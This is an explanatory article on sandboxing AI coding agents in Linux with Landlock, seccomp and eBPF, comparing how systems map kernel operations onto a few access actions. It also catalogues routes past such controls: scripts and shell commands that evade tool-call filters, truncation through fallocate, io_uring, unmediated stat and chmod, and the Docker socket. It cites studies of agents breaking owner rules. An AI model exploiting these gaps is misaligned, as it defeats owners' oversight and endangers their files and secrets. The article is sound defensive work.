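# Coarse access actions for sandboxing AI agents: what read, write, execute and remove can constrain

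## How an agent's file access reaches a check in the operating system

A sandbox for an AI agent limits what the agent's programs can do to the computer they run on. An agent here is a language model that works through tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent's most powerful tool is usually a shell, through which the model can start any program that its user could start. Those programs can make many different requests of the operating system. One way to keep the sandbox's rules short is to name only a few actions, such as read, write, execute and remove, and to grant or deny each by path. How much such rules can constrain depends first on where the operating system checks a request and what information it has at that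 point. The details below are for Linux, the system used in nearly all of the research.

### A folder, a failing test and an owner's wishes

Suppose the owner of a software project tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. The project folder has four parts, and the owner wants something different for each.

| Part of the folder | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| `src/`, the source code | read files, edit them, add new ones | delete files |
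| `run.log`, a log of every test run | add lines at the end | shorten, overwrite, rename or delete it |
| `.env`, the passwords and keys that the tests need | run tests that read it | change it, or let its contents leave the machine |
| `cache/`, the build cache | read, write and delete the files inside | delete the directory itself |

Two other wishes don't concern any single file. The network has to stay open because the build downloads packages, and the agent may commit its change (record it in the project's history with the program Git) only after the tests have passed.

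Wishes like these occur in real projects. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular code repositories keep for agents. The statements it presents as representative include "Data read from .env must not reach the network" and "Run the full test suite before committing". *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of operational safety for coding agents, has a task similar to the cache example. The agent can choose between two plausible tools, one that moves some files and adds a harmless line to a log, and one that deletes the root of a shared cache.

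The middle column of the table is an attempt to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights its task requires.

### From the model's proposal to a system call

A model produces only text, which the software around it, called the harness, turns into events on the machine. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the stored context and the tool descriptions, and the model returns a structured response. The harness extracts the tool call and its arguments, runs the call, appends the output to the list of messages and calls the model again. In their example, the first tool call the model generates is the shell command `make test`.

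The harness now starts a child process, which it can restrict before the command runs. In the harness described in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a launcher starts the child without any outside network connection. The child gives up the ability to gain further privileges, installs file rules with Landlock (a part of Linux described below), changes to the working directory, and only then passes the command to the shell `bash`. The order matters because the rules don't restrict code that runs before they are installed. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) enforce this order from outside the process. Their child waits until a privileged program has installed the policy and read it back, and if any step fails, the child is not released.

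`bash` starts `make`, `make` starts a Python interpreter, and the interpreter loads the tests, which may start more programs. None of these programs can access the disk directly. To use a file, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To read `.env`, the interpreter calls `openat` with the file's path and a set of flags. The flags specify whether the program will read or write, whether its writes should go to the end of the file, and whether the kernel should first empty the file. If the kernel allows the call, it returns a number called a file descriptor, which the program uses in later `read` and `write` calls.

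Familiar commands also make several system calls. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lists `openat`, `read`, `connect` and `sendto` for an upload with `curl`, and `openat`, `read` and `write` for a copy with `cp`. The standard tool `strace`, run with the `-f` option, shows the calls made by a process and all its children. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses it to record the new processes, file operations and network calls that result from each command an agent proposes.

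If the kernel refuses the call, the interpreter receives an error number, commonly `EPERM` or `EACCES`. Python prints a line such as "Permission denied", `make` stops, and the harness passes the printed text back to the model as the result of its tool call. That text doesn't include the rule or the reason for the refusal. Zheng and colleagues ran their kernel-level engine with and without an explanation attached to each refusal. Agents went on to comply after 97.7% of the detected violations when they received an explanation, compared with 31.4% when they received only the error.

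### Why the text of a command shows too little

The harness could have checked the command much earlier, before running `make test`, by comparing it with a list of forbidden patterns or using a second model to evaluate it. Such a check adds little overhead and can use the task and the conversation, which the kernel doesn't have.

The command `make test` names no file. Its effects depend on the project's build file and test code, and the agent may have just edited both. Sistla and colleagues note more generally that a Python script, or a shell pipeline that fills in variables as it runs, can perform file and network operations that are hard to predict from its text. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts `git commit` in a script and later runs the script. A filter that searches tool calls for `git commit` misses the commit, because the call that runs the script contains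 only the script's name.

This gap exists in widely used coding agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI each had to fetch a page from an internal host. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host, but all three agents reached it through the shell.

Zheng and colleagues compared checks on tool calls with a check in the kernel. They took 38 rules from real instruction files and had an agent write three violations of each: one through a plain tool call, one through a script, and one inside an auxiliary file with a harmless-looking entry point. Three tool-level checks (a model as judge, pattern matching, and a system that tracks information between tools) detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations. ActPlane, which checks in the kernel, detected 77.2%. All the systems detected the plain violations about equally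 well, but the tool-level checks detected almost none of those in auxiliary files.

ActPlane's developers designed this benchmark, and a language model judged the outcomes. Eighteen of the 38 rules depend on earlier events, which ActPlane tracks and the tool-level checks mostly don't, so some of the gap comes from memory rather than from where the check runs. The tool-level checks' collapse on violations inside auxiliary files is better evidence that the location of the check matters.

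A second weakness of a check inside the harness is that it may be open to tampering. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process untrusted input. They excluded coding agents because vendors control those more tightly, so the finding may not apply to them, but the principle that a program should not be able to tamper with the check on its own access still does. A component that checks every access by a program, and that the program can neither bypass nor alter, is called a reference monitor, a concept Sistla and colleagues credit to Anderson in 1972. A filter on tool calls no longer checks every access once a command starts a child process, because the child's requests go to the kernel without passing through the harness again.

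The kernel is a natural place for a reference monitor, provided that the kernel itself is sound. Sistla, Cui and Zheng and their colleagues all assume this and leave attacks on the kernel out of scope. A kernel check receives the process, the file and the operation, but not the purpose. It therefore cannot distinguish a deletion in `cache/` that the owner wanted for a clean build from one that happened because the model misread an error message.

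### Which checks can refuse a request, and which only observe

Several mechanisms can examine the interpreter's `openat` call, and they differ in what information they get and in whether they act in time.

The earliest check is a seccomp filter, a small program that a process installs to screen its own system calls and those of its children. It runs before the kernel carries out the call, and it can let the call through, log it, return an error instead or kill the process. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments. For `openat`, the path argument is a pointer, the memory address where the text of the path is stored, and a filter cannot follow pointers. It can therefore forbid all `openat` calls or refuse certain flags, but it cannot distinguish `.env` from `src/main.py`.

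The filter is not allowed to read the path from memory because another thread could change the path between the check and its use, a problem known as a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes the filters as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

Rules about paths have to be checked later, after the kernel has worked out which file the path refers to. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework provides hooks for such checks. An LSM hook is a place in the kernel code just before an access to a file, process or socket. There the kernel calls any security module registered for that hook, and abandons the operation if the module returns an error. By then the kernel holds its own record of the file, so a program can no longer substitute a different path between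 the check and the access.

Landlock, one of two ways of using these hooks that matter for agents, is a security module that lets an ordinary program restrict itself and its future children without administrator rights. Its goal is to restrict "ambient rights", the access a process has merely because of the user it runs as (Salaün, 2025, *Landlock*). Landlock adds a layer on top of the existing controls, so it can only take rights away.

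The other way is to write a custom check as an eBPF program. eBPF lets a user with sufficient privileges load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to hooks. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that a verifier inspects each program when it loads and rejects it if it might loop forever or access memory outside its bounds. A program attached to an LSM hook in the ordinary way returns 0 to allow the operation and an error code to deny it. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a program of the same type attached to a control group (a set of processes that the kernel manages together) instead returns 0 to deny and 1 to allow, so confusing the two conventions can make a sandbox allow operations it should deny.

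eBPF programs can also attach to tracepoints, which are fixed reporting points throughout the kernel, and to kprobes, which one can place on almost any kernel routine. Galletta draws the line sharply: an LSM hook makes an event controllable, while tracepoints and kprobes make it only observable, good for raising an alert. ActPlane stretches this a little. It uses LSM hooks where a rule is to block an operation, and tracepoints where a rule is to kill the offending process after the operation. That can stop an agent from trying a second route, but if the operation was the deletion of `run.log`, the log is gone.

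Some descriptions of sandboxes do not make this distinction. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places its checks at `sys_enter`, a tracepoint at the start of every system call, but does not explain how a program at that point refuses the call.

A hook's exact position matters even when the hook can refuse an operation. Cui and colleagues tested ActPlane against 19 security properties that they had set for their own system. They report, among other shortcomings, that ActPlane denied an attempt to create a forbidden file only after an empty file had been created. ContractWarden attaches a check to `inode_create`, the hook for file creation itself.

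### What Unix permission bits contribute

The few actions in today's sandbox rules closely resemble the much older Unix file permissions. Every file on a Unix system has separate read, write and execute bits for its owner, for a group of users and for everybody else. On an ordinary file, these bits control whether a program may read the contents, change them or run the file.

The meanings are less obvious for a directory, which is a table of names that each point to a file. Read permission allows a program to list the names. Write permission allows it to create, rename and delete entries. Execute permission allows it to pass through the directory to reach a file whose name it already knows. In Lu and colleagues' model for agents, reading a directory likewise means listing it, and writing to it means creating or deleting entries.

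Deleting a file is therefore a write to its directory. The system call for deletion, `unlink`, removes a name from the directory's table, and the kernel frees the contents once no name or open descriptor refers to them. The kernel doesn't check the file's own permission bits, so a user who may write to and pass through a directory can delete a read-only file in it, except in shared directories such as `/tmp`, where an extra bit reserves deletion for the owner of the file or of the directory.

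The write bit on `run.log` lets a program both append lines and empty the file. To protect the log from deletion, the owner would have to remove write permission on the project folder itself, which would also stop the agent from creating any file at the folder's top level. The agent normally runs under the owner's own account, so it could restore that permission anyway, as the owner of any file or directory can.

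Through LSM hooks, a security module can refuse access that the permission bits allow, whoever owns the file. The hooks also divide file access more finely than the three bits do. ContractWarden attaches separate checks to opening a file (`file_open`), creating one (`inode_create`), truncating one (`path_truncate`), deleting one (`inode_unlink`) and renaming one (`inode_rename`). Because deletion has its own hook, a rule could block the agent from deleting `run.log` and still let it create files in the same directory.

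## How many kernel operations are mapped onto a few actions

People who write sandbox rules rarely work with hooks directly. They choose from a short list of actions, the sandbox's action vocabulary, which here consists of read, write, execute and remove. A table called a mapping assigns each kernel operation to one or more of these actions. An operation is any kind of request that the kernel can distinguish in its checks, such as truncating or renaming a file. If two operations map to the same action, no policy can allow one and refuse the other, and the difference between them is called an erased distinction.

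### Building a mapping operation by operation

Opening a file doesn't correspond to a single action, so the mapping has to inspect the flags of `openat` to tell which actions the program needs. Salaün explains that Landlock checks access when the program opens the file, and not again at the later `read` and `write` calls. Landlock also doesn't restrict files that a process opened before it sandboxed itself. If a harness opens `.env` and passes the open descriptor to the shell, the shell can read the file through that descriptor despite a rule against reading `.env`.

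Creating a file adds a name to a directory, so it maps to write on that directory. The system call `creat` makes a new file only if the name is free. If the file already exists, `creat` opens and empties it, and Landlock then requires an extra right for truncation, which Salaün describes as particularly surprising. The call's arguments are the same in both cases, so the check must also determine whether the file exists.

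Appending also depends on an `openat` flag, and with four actions it can only map to write. To enforce a separate append action, a sandbox must do more than check this flag when a program opens the file, because the program can normally clear the flag later with `fcntl` and then write anywhere in the file.

Truncation shortens a file, often to nothing, and it also maps to write. A program can truncate a file with `truncate`, with `ftruncate` on an open descriptor, or with a flag to `openat`. Salaün points out that a program can combine this flag with read-only access. If the mapping considered only the access mode, it would classify such a call as a read, and a program with permission only to read `run.log` could erase its contents.

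Three operations change a file's names without changing its contents. `unlink` deletes a name and maps to remove. `link` gives an existing file a second name, which is a write to the directory that receives the name. `rename` deletes the old name and adds a new one, so it requires remove on the source directory and write on the destination directory. If another file already has the new name, that file loses it, so a careful mapping also requires remove on the destination directory.

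Links and renames also cause a problem for path-based rules. If an agent may read `cache/` but not `.env`, it could try to give `.env` a second name inside `cache/`. Landlock refuses a link or a move to another directory if the file would gain access rights there. No single action expresses this condition, because it depends on the rights in both directories.

Changing a file's mode (its permission bits) usually counts as write, and using `stat` to get its size, owner and modification time usually counts as read. Neither fits well, because both operations concern data about the file and not its contents. A build tool such as `make` has to `stat` files to decide what to rebuild, and the owner may be happy to allow that for files whose contents should stay private. Directory listing is simpler, since its call, `getdents`, maps to read.

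A memory map makes a file's contents appear in the program's own memory, where the program reads and changes them without further system calls. The kernel has to decide when the program requests the map, and again the arguments determine the action:

- A read-only map requires read.
- A shared writable map requires write as well, because the changes reach the file. A private writable map doesn't, because the kernel keeps the changes in a copy.
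- An executable map, the normal way to load a shared library, belongs under execute.

Finally, `execve` starts a program from a file and maps to execute. When the agent runs `python test.py`, the kernel executes the Python interpreter, which only reads `test.py`. Withholding execute on `src/` therefore doesn't stop the agent from running code it has written there if it is allowed to start the interpreter.

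Some calls need two actions because they involve two objects. Lu and colleagues give the example of `sendfile`, which copies data from a file to another file or to a socket (an endpoint of a network connection) without passing it through the program. It requires read on the source and write on the destination. A check on the socket alone would not detect that the data came from `.env`.

### Published mappings side by side

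*bpfbox* (Findlay, Somayaji and Barrera, 2020) provides an early mapping built on eBPF programs at LSM hooks. It confines ordinary Linux programs, such as web servers, with rules that name a path and one or more of nine flags. For example, `fs("/var/log/my_log", read|append)` lets a program read a log and add to it. The table compares bpfbox with Landlock and three systems built for agents. It omits the common prefix from the names of Landlock's rights.

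| Operation | Landlock (Salaün) | bpfbox (Findlay and colleagues) | ClawLess (Lu and colleagues) | ActPlane (Zheng and colleagues) | ContractWarden (Cui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, read or write | `READ_FILE`, `WRITE_FILE` | `read`, `write` | Read, Write | `open`, `read`, `write` | `file_open` |
| Create | `MAKE_REG` | `write` on the directory | Write or Append on the directory | – | `inode_create` |
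| Append | – | `append` | Append | – | – |
| Truncate | `TRUNCATE` | – | – | – | `path_truncate` |
| Rename | `REMOVE_FILE` and `MAKE_REG`, plus `REFER` between directories | – | – | – | `inode_rename`, both ends |
| Link | `MAKE_REG`, plus `REFER` between directories | `link` | – | – | – |
| Unlink | `REMOVE_FILE` | `rm` | Write on the directory | `unlink` | `inode_unlink` |
| Change mode | – | `setattr` | – | – | – |
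| Stat | – | `getattr` | Visible | – | – |
| List a directory | `READ_DIR` | – | Read | – | – |
| Memory map | – | – | Read, Write | – | – |
| Exec | `EXECUTE` | `exec` | NoExecute | `exec` | – |

A dash means the published list has no separate entry for the operation, though another check may still block it. For instance, a program has to open a file before mapping it into memory, so a refusal at `file_open` also prevents the mapping.

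The Landlock, bpfbox and ClawLess columns list actions that a policy can name, whereas the last two columns list hooks. Cui and colleagues attach ContractWarden to six file hooks and four socket hooks, but a contract offers three choices for each file or directory: `allow`, `deny` and `no_egress`, which permits local use but blocks the network afterwards. All of the file checks enforce the same `deny`, so an owner cannot use it to let an agent append to `run.log` but not delete it. The extra hooks also protect a denied file from truncation and renaming. In one of the system's 19 security tests, programs tried to write, create, truncate, rename and unlink protected files, and none of the 30 runs left a forbidden effect.

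ActPlane has a richer rule vocabulary than ContractWarden but a shorter list of file operations behind it. Its rules can name five actions on files (`exec`, `open`, `read`, `write` and `unlink`) and two on network endpoints. They can also match a word in the command line, so a rule can apply to `git commit` without affecting other uses of Git. But Zheng and colleagues list no hook for truncation, renaming or linking.

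ClawLess (Lu et al.) has the most explicit table mapping system calls to permissions. It defines five permissions (Read, Write, NoExecute, Append and Visible) whose meaning depends on the type of object. Read covers `read`, `mmap` and `sendfile` on a file, `getdents` on a directory, and `recvfrom` and `recvmsg` on a socket. Write covers `write` on a file, and `sendto` and `sendmsg` on a socket. Visible lets a process refer to an object without seeing its contents, and the table maps `stat` to it.

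NoExecute is an inverted permission, so whoever holds it on a file may not run that file. The inversion lets Lu and colleagues state a simple rule for three levels of trust: a sandbox for downloaded scripts may hold no permission that the agent lacks, and the agent may hold none that the monitor above it lacks. An ordinary execute permission would break this rule, because the less trusted level should be the one to run a strange program. With NoExecute, the agent holds the permission on a downloaded script and the sandbox doesn't, so the script can run only in the sandbox.

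Several calls appear under two permissions in this table, for different reasons. `sendfile` is under Read and Write because it needs both, Read for the source and Write for the destination. `mmap` is also under Read and Write, but its arguments determine which one applies. `creat` is under Write and Append on a directory, presumably because either is enough, since Lu and colleagues describe Append on a directory as creation only and Write as creation and deletion. An engineer implementing the table would need to know these differences, which the table's columns don't show.

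Most cells in the table give only a few sample calls, so the full mapping may include the missing entries for truncation, renaming and linking. Lu and colleagues argue that the system call interface is now stable enough for a comprehensive mapping, but they do not say how many calls theirs covers. They also report no experiments, including any test of whether the system refuses what its policies forbid.

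Such a table is harder to implement than it looks. The example handler for `read` receives a descriptor number and has to convert it into a path using a separate lookup table. The number identifies a file only within one process, and programs can duplicate descriptors or pass them to each other. The lookup table has to track all of this, or the handler will apply the rule for the wrong file.

bpfbox runs into the same difficulty with files that don't exist yet. When it loads a policy, it converts each path into the number by which the filesystem identifies the file, so swapping in another file under the same name doesn't fool it. A new file has no such number in advance. Findlay and colleagues therefore treat creation as a special case. A program with `write` on a directory may create files there, and for each new file bpfbox adds a temporary rule that lets the process read, write, link and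 delete it. The rule disappears when the process exits or changes to another policy. Permission to create thus includes permission to delete what one has created, a combination that the nine flags by themselves don't imply.

### Which policies a mapping can express

A short argument shows what any such mapping can and cannot do. It uses the twelve operations from the construction above, with each call's arguments fixed so that the operation belongs to exactly one action. The open is for reading, the memory map is shared and writable so that it can overwrite a file in place, and rename is, for now, assigned to remove alone.

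| Action | Operations in its class |
|---|---|
| read | open for reading, list a directory, stat |
| write | create, append, truncate, link, change mode, overwrite through a memory map |
| execute | exec |
| remove | unlink, rename |

A policy grants a set *G* of actions for a given path. It permits an operation *o* if and only if the operation's action, *m*(*o*), is in *G*. Operations in the same class have the same action, so the policy permits either all of them or none. A policy can permit any union of classes by granting the corresponding actions. A policy can therefore permit a given set of operations and no others if and only if that set is a union of classes.

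In the project folder, the agent may read, edit and add files in `src/` but not delete them. If the owner doesn't mind links and mode changes, the operations to allow are exactly the nine in the read and write classes, so a policy can grant those two actions. For `run.log`, the owner wants to allow appending but not truncating or overwriting. All three operations are in the write class, so granting write permits them along with the rest of the six in that class, and withholding it prevents the agent from logging anything.

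In general, when the set of operations the owner wants to allow is not a union of classes, at least one class contains both a wanted and an unwanted operation. The owner can only grant or withhold the whole class, so they must either allow the unwanted operation or block the wanted one.

Which action an operation is mapped to can matter as much as how many actions there are. Many programs, including GNU `sed` when it edits a file in place, save a file by writing a new copy under a temporary name and renaming it over the original. If rename is in the remove class, an agent that may not delete files in `src/` cannot edit them with `sed -i` either. Moving rename to the write class allows the edit, but it also lets the agent destroy `main.py` by renaming another file over it. Neither choice suits an owner who wants to allow saving but prevent the loss of files, because the kernel performs the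 same operation in both cases.

The condition changes slightly for operations that require several actions. If rename requires both remove and write, as it should, a policy permits it only if *G* contains both. An owner can test whether any policy fits a wanted set of operations by granting every action those operations require and checking what else becomes possible. If these grants permit an unwanted operation, so does every other policy that permits the wanted set, because it must include the same grants. For example, an owner who wants to permit only renaming within a directory has to grant remove and write, which also permits unlinking and truncating.

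Twelve operations have 2¹² = 4,096 possible permitted sets, but four actions can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 of them, or one in 256. This limit holds even when an operation needs several actions, because the permitted set depends only on which of the four actions the owner grants.

This ratio proves very little, because most of the 4,096 sets are useless, such as the one that permits truncating and linking a file but not opening it. The ratio also depends heavily on how one counts. If the owner writes separate rules for the four parts of the project folder, four actions give 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, compared with 4,096⁴ for twelve operations. The ratio rises from 256 to more than four billion, although the owner's wishes haven't changed and the sandbox meets them no worse than before.

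A mapping that allows more combinations of rights can still lack the useful ones. Landlock's 17 filesystem rights have 131,072 combinations in theory, but none lets an agent append to `run.log` without also letting it overwrite the log, because `WRITE_FILE` covers both. Seven of the 17 rights distinguish types of object that a program can create, from regular files to block devices, which adds many combinations that the owner of this project will never need. bpfbox's nine flags have only 512 combinations, but one of them allows appending to the log without overwriting it. The useful measure of a mapping is how many of the policies people want can be expressed exactly, and how much harm the nearest available policy does in the other cases.

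### Operations that the mapping leaves out

A mapping can also fail by assigning an operation to no action. The sandbox then applies its default to that operation, whatever the owner writes in the policy. When a mapping instead merges two operations into one action, the owner can at least choose between permitting too much and blocking too much.

The first version of Landlock contained an example of each default. It had no right for truncation, so it always allowed truncation, even when its rules blocked opening the same file for writing. It also had no right for moving or linking files between directories, and it always denied these operations. Salaün records that version 2 of the interface added the right `REFER` for these operations and version 3 added `TRUNCATE`. Salaün's March 2026 edition lists 16 filesystem rights, and the October edition adds one for connecting to Unix sockets (channels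 between local programs) by path.

The October documentation lists nine families of calls that Landlock cannot currently restrict, among them `stat`, `chmod`, `chown` and `fcntl`. A sandboxed agent without permission to read `.env` can still learn the file's size and when it last changed. If it runs under the owner's account, it can also change the file's permission bits. Landlock would still stop the agent from opening the file to read it, but the change could make the file readable to other users of the machine or break tests that depend on it.

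A reference monitor has to check every access, a requirement known as complete mediation. A small set of actions can meet this requirement, and adding more doesn't by itself close gaps in coverage. A sandbox with a single action, "use", covering all twelve operations would mediate completely, though it would be nearly useless except for denying all access. A sandbox with fifty narrow actions would fail the requirement if none of them covered `rename`, because an agent could get rid of a protected log by moving it.

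A sandbox can approach complete mediation by refusing whatever its policy doesn't explicitly allow. Findlay and colleagues' bpfbox denies a confined program access to devices, kernel modules and other processes unless its policy lists them. But bpfbox can refuse an operation only where it has attached a check, so denying by default still depends on a complete set of hooks.

Each program that uses Landlock declares which rights its rules handle, and Landlock generally doesn't restrict the others. Salaün says this permissive default is meant to keep a system update from making a sandbox stricter and breaking applications. As a result, a program written before the truncation right existed still allows truncation on a newer kernel until somebody updates the program. Landlock now does the reverse for capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides the administrator's authority. If a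 program restricts their use, any capability that a future kernel introduces stays forbidden until a rule allows it.

Designers of the newer systems take this limit into account when they state their guarantees. Zheng and colleagues guarantee that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook, but the guarantee doesn't cover events that reach no hook. They tested it on 361 safety tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and 28 of those remained unsafe with it. Some of the 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane isn't designed to assess. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside it by a route that no hook observed, even though the policy had a rule against the intended effect. Cui and colleagues likewise limit their claims to declared files and supported paths. When a contract protects a directory,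 ContractWarden recognises a new file inside it by walking up through the parent directories. In their test, it matched a file at a depth of 31 but not at 32.

Coverage also depends on where the mapping is applied. A table of system calls has to include every call with the same effect, and Linux has several for most purposes. For example, `open`, `openat` and the newer `openat2` all open files. The table also has to account for `io_uring`, an interface through which a program places requests to open, read or send in a queue it shares with the kernel. The kernel can carry out many of these requests without a separate system call for each, so a check at the start of `openat` doesn't run for them. LSM hooks give better coverage because the kernel reaches them whether a request comes through a system call or `io_uring`.

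Even at the hooks, two operations in different classes can have the same effect. On some filesystems a program can shorten a file with `fallocate`, a call mainly meant for reserving disk space, by using it to remove a range of the contents. This works on any file the program has opened for writing, even without Landlock's `TRUNCATE` right. Salaün's October edition mentions this route, which the March edition doesn't, and strongly recommends granting `WRITE_FILE` and `TRUNCATE` together or not at all. A policy author who follows that advice treats two of the 17 listed rights as one.

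## The case that a few actions are enough

Salaün's advice to grant two rights together fits a broader view that most differences between operations don't belong in a policy. On this view, the owner should only decide which paths the agent can reach and choose read or write access for each.

The case is strongest for files the agent has no reason to access. A policy that grants no action on a path permits no operation there, however the mapping groups operations, provided the sandbox checks every access. The distinctions lost by grouping operations therefore matter only in paths the owner has opened, not in the owner's SSH keys, browser data or other projects. For a coding task, the open paths may be one folder plus the system's programs and libraries.

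A short policy is also easier to check. If it consists of readable paths and writable paths, the owner can see what the agent could damage by reading the writable list, without knowing that `creat` may empty a file or that `rename` removes a name. Measuring how many mistakes this prevents would require a study of people writing policies.

An ordinary user can also have the kernel enforce such a policy on every program the agent starts. Systems that attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks can enforce richer rules, but loading those programs generally requires administrator rights or a special capability, which developers often don't have on their own machines (Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Sandlock*).

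### How a Landlock ruleset decides

Landlock is the part of Linux that makes this possible without privilege. Salaün describes how a program restricts itself in four steps:

1. It calls `landlock_create_ruleset` with the list of rights that the ruleset handles. Landlock will deny every handled right unless a rule grants it.
2. It adds rules with `landlock_add_rule`. Each rule names a directory or file and the rights it grants there and on everything beneath.
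3. It gives up the ability to gain privileges, for example through `sudo`. Otherwise an unprivileged program could start a privileged one under restrictions that the privileged program doesn't expect.
4. It calls `landlock_restrict_self`, and from then on the ruleset applies.

In Salaün's example, the ruleset handles all 16 filesystem rights of that edition, and one path rule grants reading, listing and executing under `/usr`. The program can run and read what is in `/usr`, but it can't open a file anywhere else.

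More exactly, let *H* be the handled rights, and let each rule be a pair (*p*, *A*) of a path and a set of rights. The ruleset allows right *r* on file *f* if *r* is not in *H*, or if some rule has *r* in *A* and its path *p* is *f* itself or a directory above it. (The right to move files between directories is an exception, because Landlock denies it even when the ruleset doesn't handle it.)

Rights therefore accumulate on the way down the file tree, and no rule can take one away. If one rule grants writing on the project folder and another grants only reading on the `.env` file inside it, the agent can still write `.env`. According to the documentation of Assay, a small sandbox tool, when a policy denies a path inside an allowed one, the tool warns that Landlock cannot enforce the denial and falls back to logging only, unless the user has set it to exit instead. Salaün recommends granting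 rights as far down the tree as possible, for instance on `~/doc/` and `~/tmp/` separately rather than on the home directory above them.

A restricted program can add further rulesets, up to 16 layers, but nothing can remove a layer. Every layer must allow an access for it to succeed. A second layer could protect `.env`, but it would have to grant access to every other item in the folder individually, so it would not grant access to any file created at the top level later.

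Each new thread or process inherits its parent's layers, so the same rules apply to everything that `make test` starts. Landlock also stops a sandboxed process from using `ptrace`, the debugging interface, on a process with more rights than it has. Without that limit, the agent could take control of the owner's editor and read files through it.

Services that were already running outside the sandbox don't inherit its restrictions. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that access to the socket of Docker, a program that runs containers, effectively grants access to the whole host. The Docker service carries out requests with its own rights. To know what the agent can reach, an owner has to consider such services as well as paths.

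### A policy with two grades

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* uses Landlock in close to the simplest way possible. The work trains a model on shell tasks, so it needs a sandbox for every command the model generates. Its policy has two sets of rights:

| Set | Rights | Granted on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | read a file, list a directory, execute | a fixed set of system paths |
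| Read-write | the same three, plus write a file, make and remove entries of any type | the task's working directory |

The sandbox also starts each command in a network namespace (a separate copy of the network system) with no outside connection. If *P* is the command and its descendants, *W* is the working directory and *S* is the system paths, the stated guarantees are writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*, reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *S*, and net(*P*) = ∅. The last part of the specification is a time limit.

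This policy suits its setting well because each task has its own folder, with a median of three files in the standard dataset, and needs no downloads. If the model ruins the folder, only that attempt at the task is lost.

Even here, the developers added a filter that rejects commands whose text matches recursive deletion or a fork bomb (a program that copies itself until the machine stalls). They explain that such commands would still be destructive inside the permitted write set. The filter partly restores the distinction between writing and removing that the read-write set lacks, but only by matching the text of commands.

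The 13 rights in the read-write set come from Landlock's first version, which had no right for truncation. The specification doesn't say whether the ruleset handles truncation. If it does, Landlock refuses truncation everywhere, and a command such as `echo done > result.txt` fails when `result.txt` already exists. If it doesn't, a command can call `truncate` on any file its user may write, inside or outside *W*, and the first guarantee is false. So a short, readable policy can have a gap that only someone who knows the mapping would notice.

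### The project folder under two grades

The owner of the example project could apply this policy most simply by making the whole folder read-write. A more careful option is to make the folder read-only, then grant the read-write set on `src/` and `cache/` and write access to the file `run.log`. Both options keep the network off. The table assumes a version that handles truncation and grants truncation wherever it grants writing.

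| The owner's wish | Whole folder read-write | Grades set by path |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and add files in `src/`, but don't delete | Deletion possible | Deletion possible |
| Only add lines to `run.log` | Agent can empty, rename or delete it | Agent can empty or overwrite it, but not rename or delete it |
| Let tests read `.env`, but don't change it | Change possible | Met |
| Keep the contents of `.env` on the machine | Met for the sandboxed programs | Met for the sandboxed programs |
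| Clean `cache/`, but keep the directory | Deletion of the directory possible | Met |
| Download packages | Not possible | Not possible |
| Commit only after the tests pass | Agent can commit at any time | Agent cannot commit at all |

The improvement from the first column to the second comes entirely from paths and needs no new action. Landlock's rights to make and remove entries apply to a directory's contents, not to the directory itself. An agent with the read-write set on `cache/` can empty it, but deleting `cache/` would require a remove right on the project folder. The same rule prevents the agent from deleting `run.log`.

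Withholding the remove rights on `src/` would prevent deletion there too, but at the cost of breaking `sed -i`.

Keeping `.env` on the machine is less secure than the table suggests, because the harness passes test output back to the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, a test that prints a password sends it off the machine. Turning off the network for child processes doesn't prevent this, since the harness still has network access.

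### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

The ban on network access is the least practical part of the two-grade policy, because real builds download packages. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for this situation. It has only read and write permissions for files, but a supervisor process can make further decisions while the agent's programs run.

Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point that can decide it soundly. Rules about file paths and network ports don't depend on what happens later, so Landlock enforces them, and a seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Other decisions need data that exists only at run time, such as the address a program is connecting to or the arguments it passes when starting another program. For these, the filter makes the kernel pause the call and notify the supervisor, which can allow it, refuse it or carry it out on the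 program's behalf. Sandlock denies the operation if none of its parts can decide a rule without a race condition.

Salaün's documentation warns against enforcing kernel restrictions from an ordinary process, because race conditions can occur and the process may copy the kernel's logic incorrectly. To avoid a race when a program opens a connection, Sandlock's supervisor reads the destination from the program's memory once, checks its own copy, and connects the program's socket using that copy, so another thread can't swap the address after the check. To protect the arguments of a new program, it freezes every process that could change the relevant memory. File paths never go through the supervisor's policy callback, and Landlock still decides access to them.

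The owner or harness supplies the callback, a function that could, for example, cut off the network as soon as the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng stress that a program's name and arguments are only a signal for tightening the policy, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own.

Sandlock can also connect several commands with pipes and give each its own policy. The owner of the example project could use this to protect the log without an append action. The tests would run without write access to `run.log`, and a pipe would carry their output to a fixed program that can only add lines to the file. The tests could still send false lines, because Sandlock doesn't control what passes through a pipe, but they couldn't erase earlier ones.

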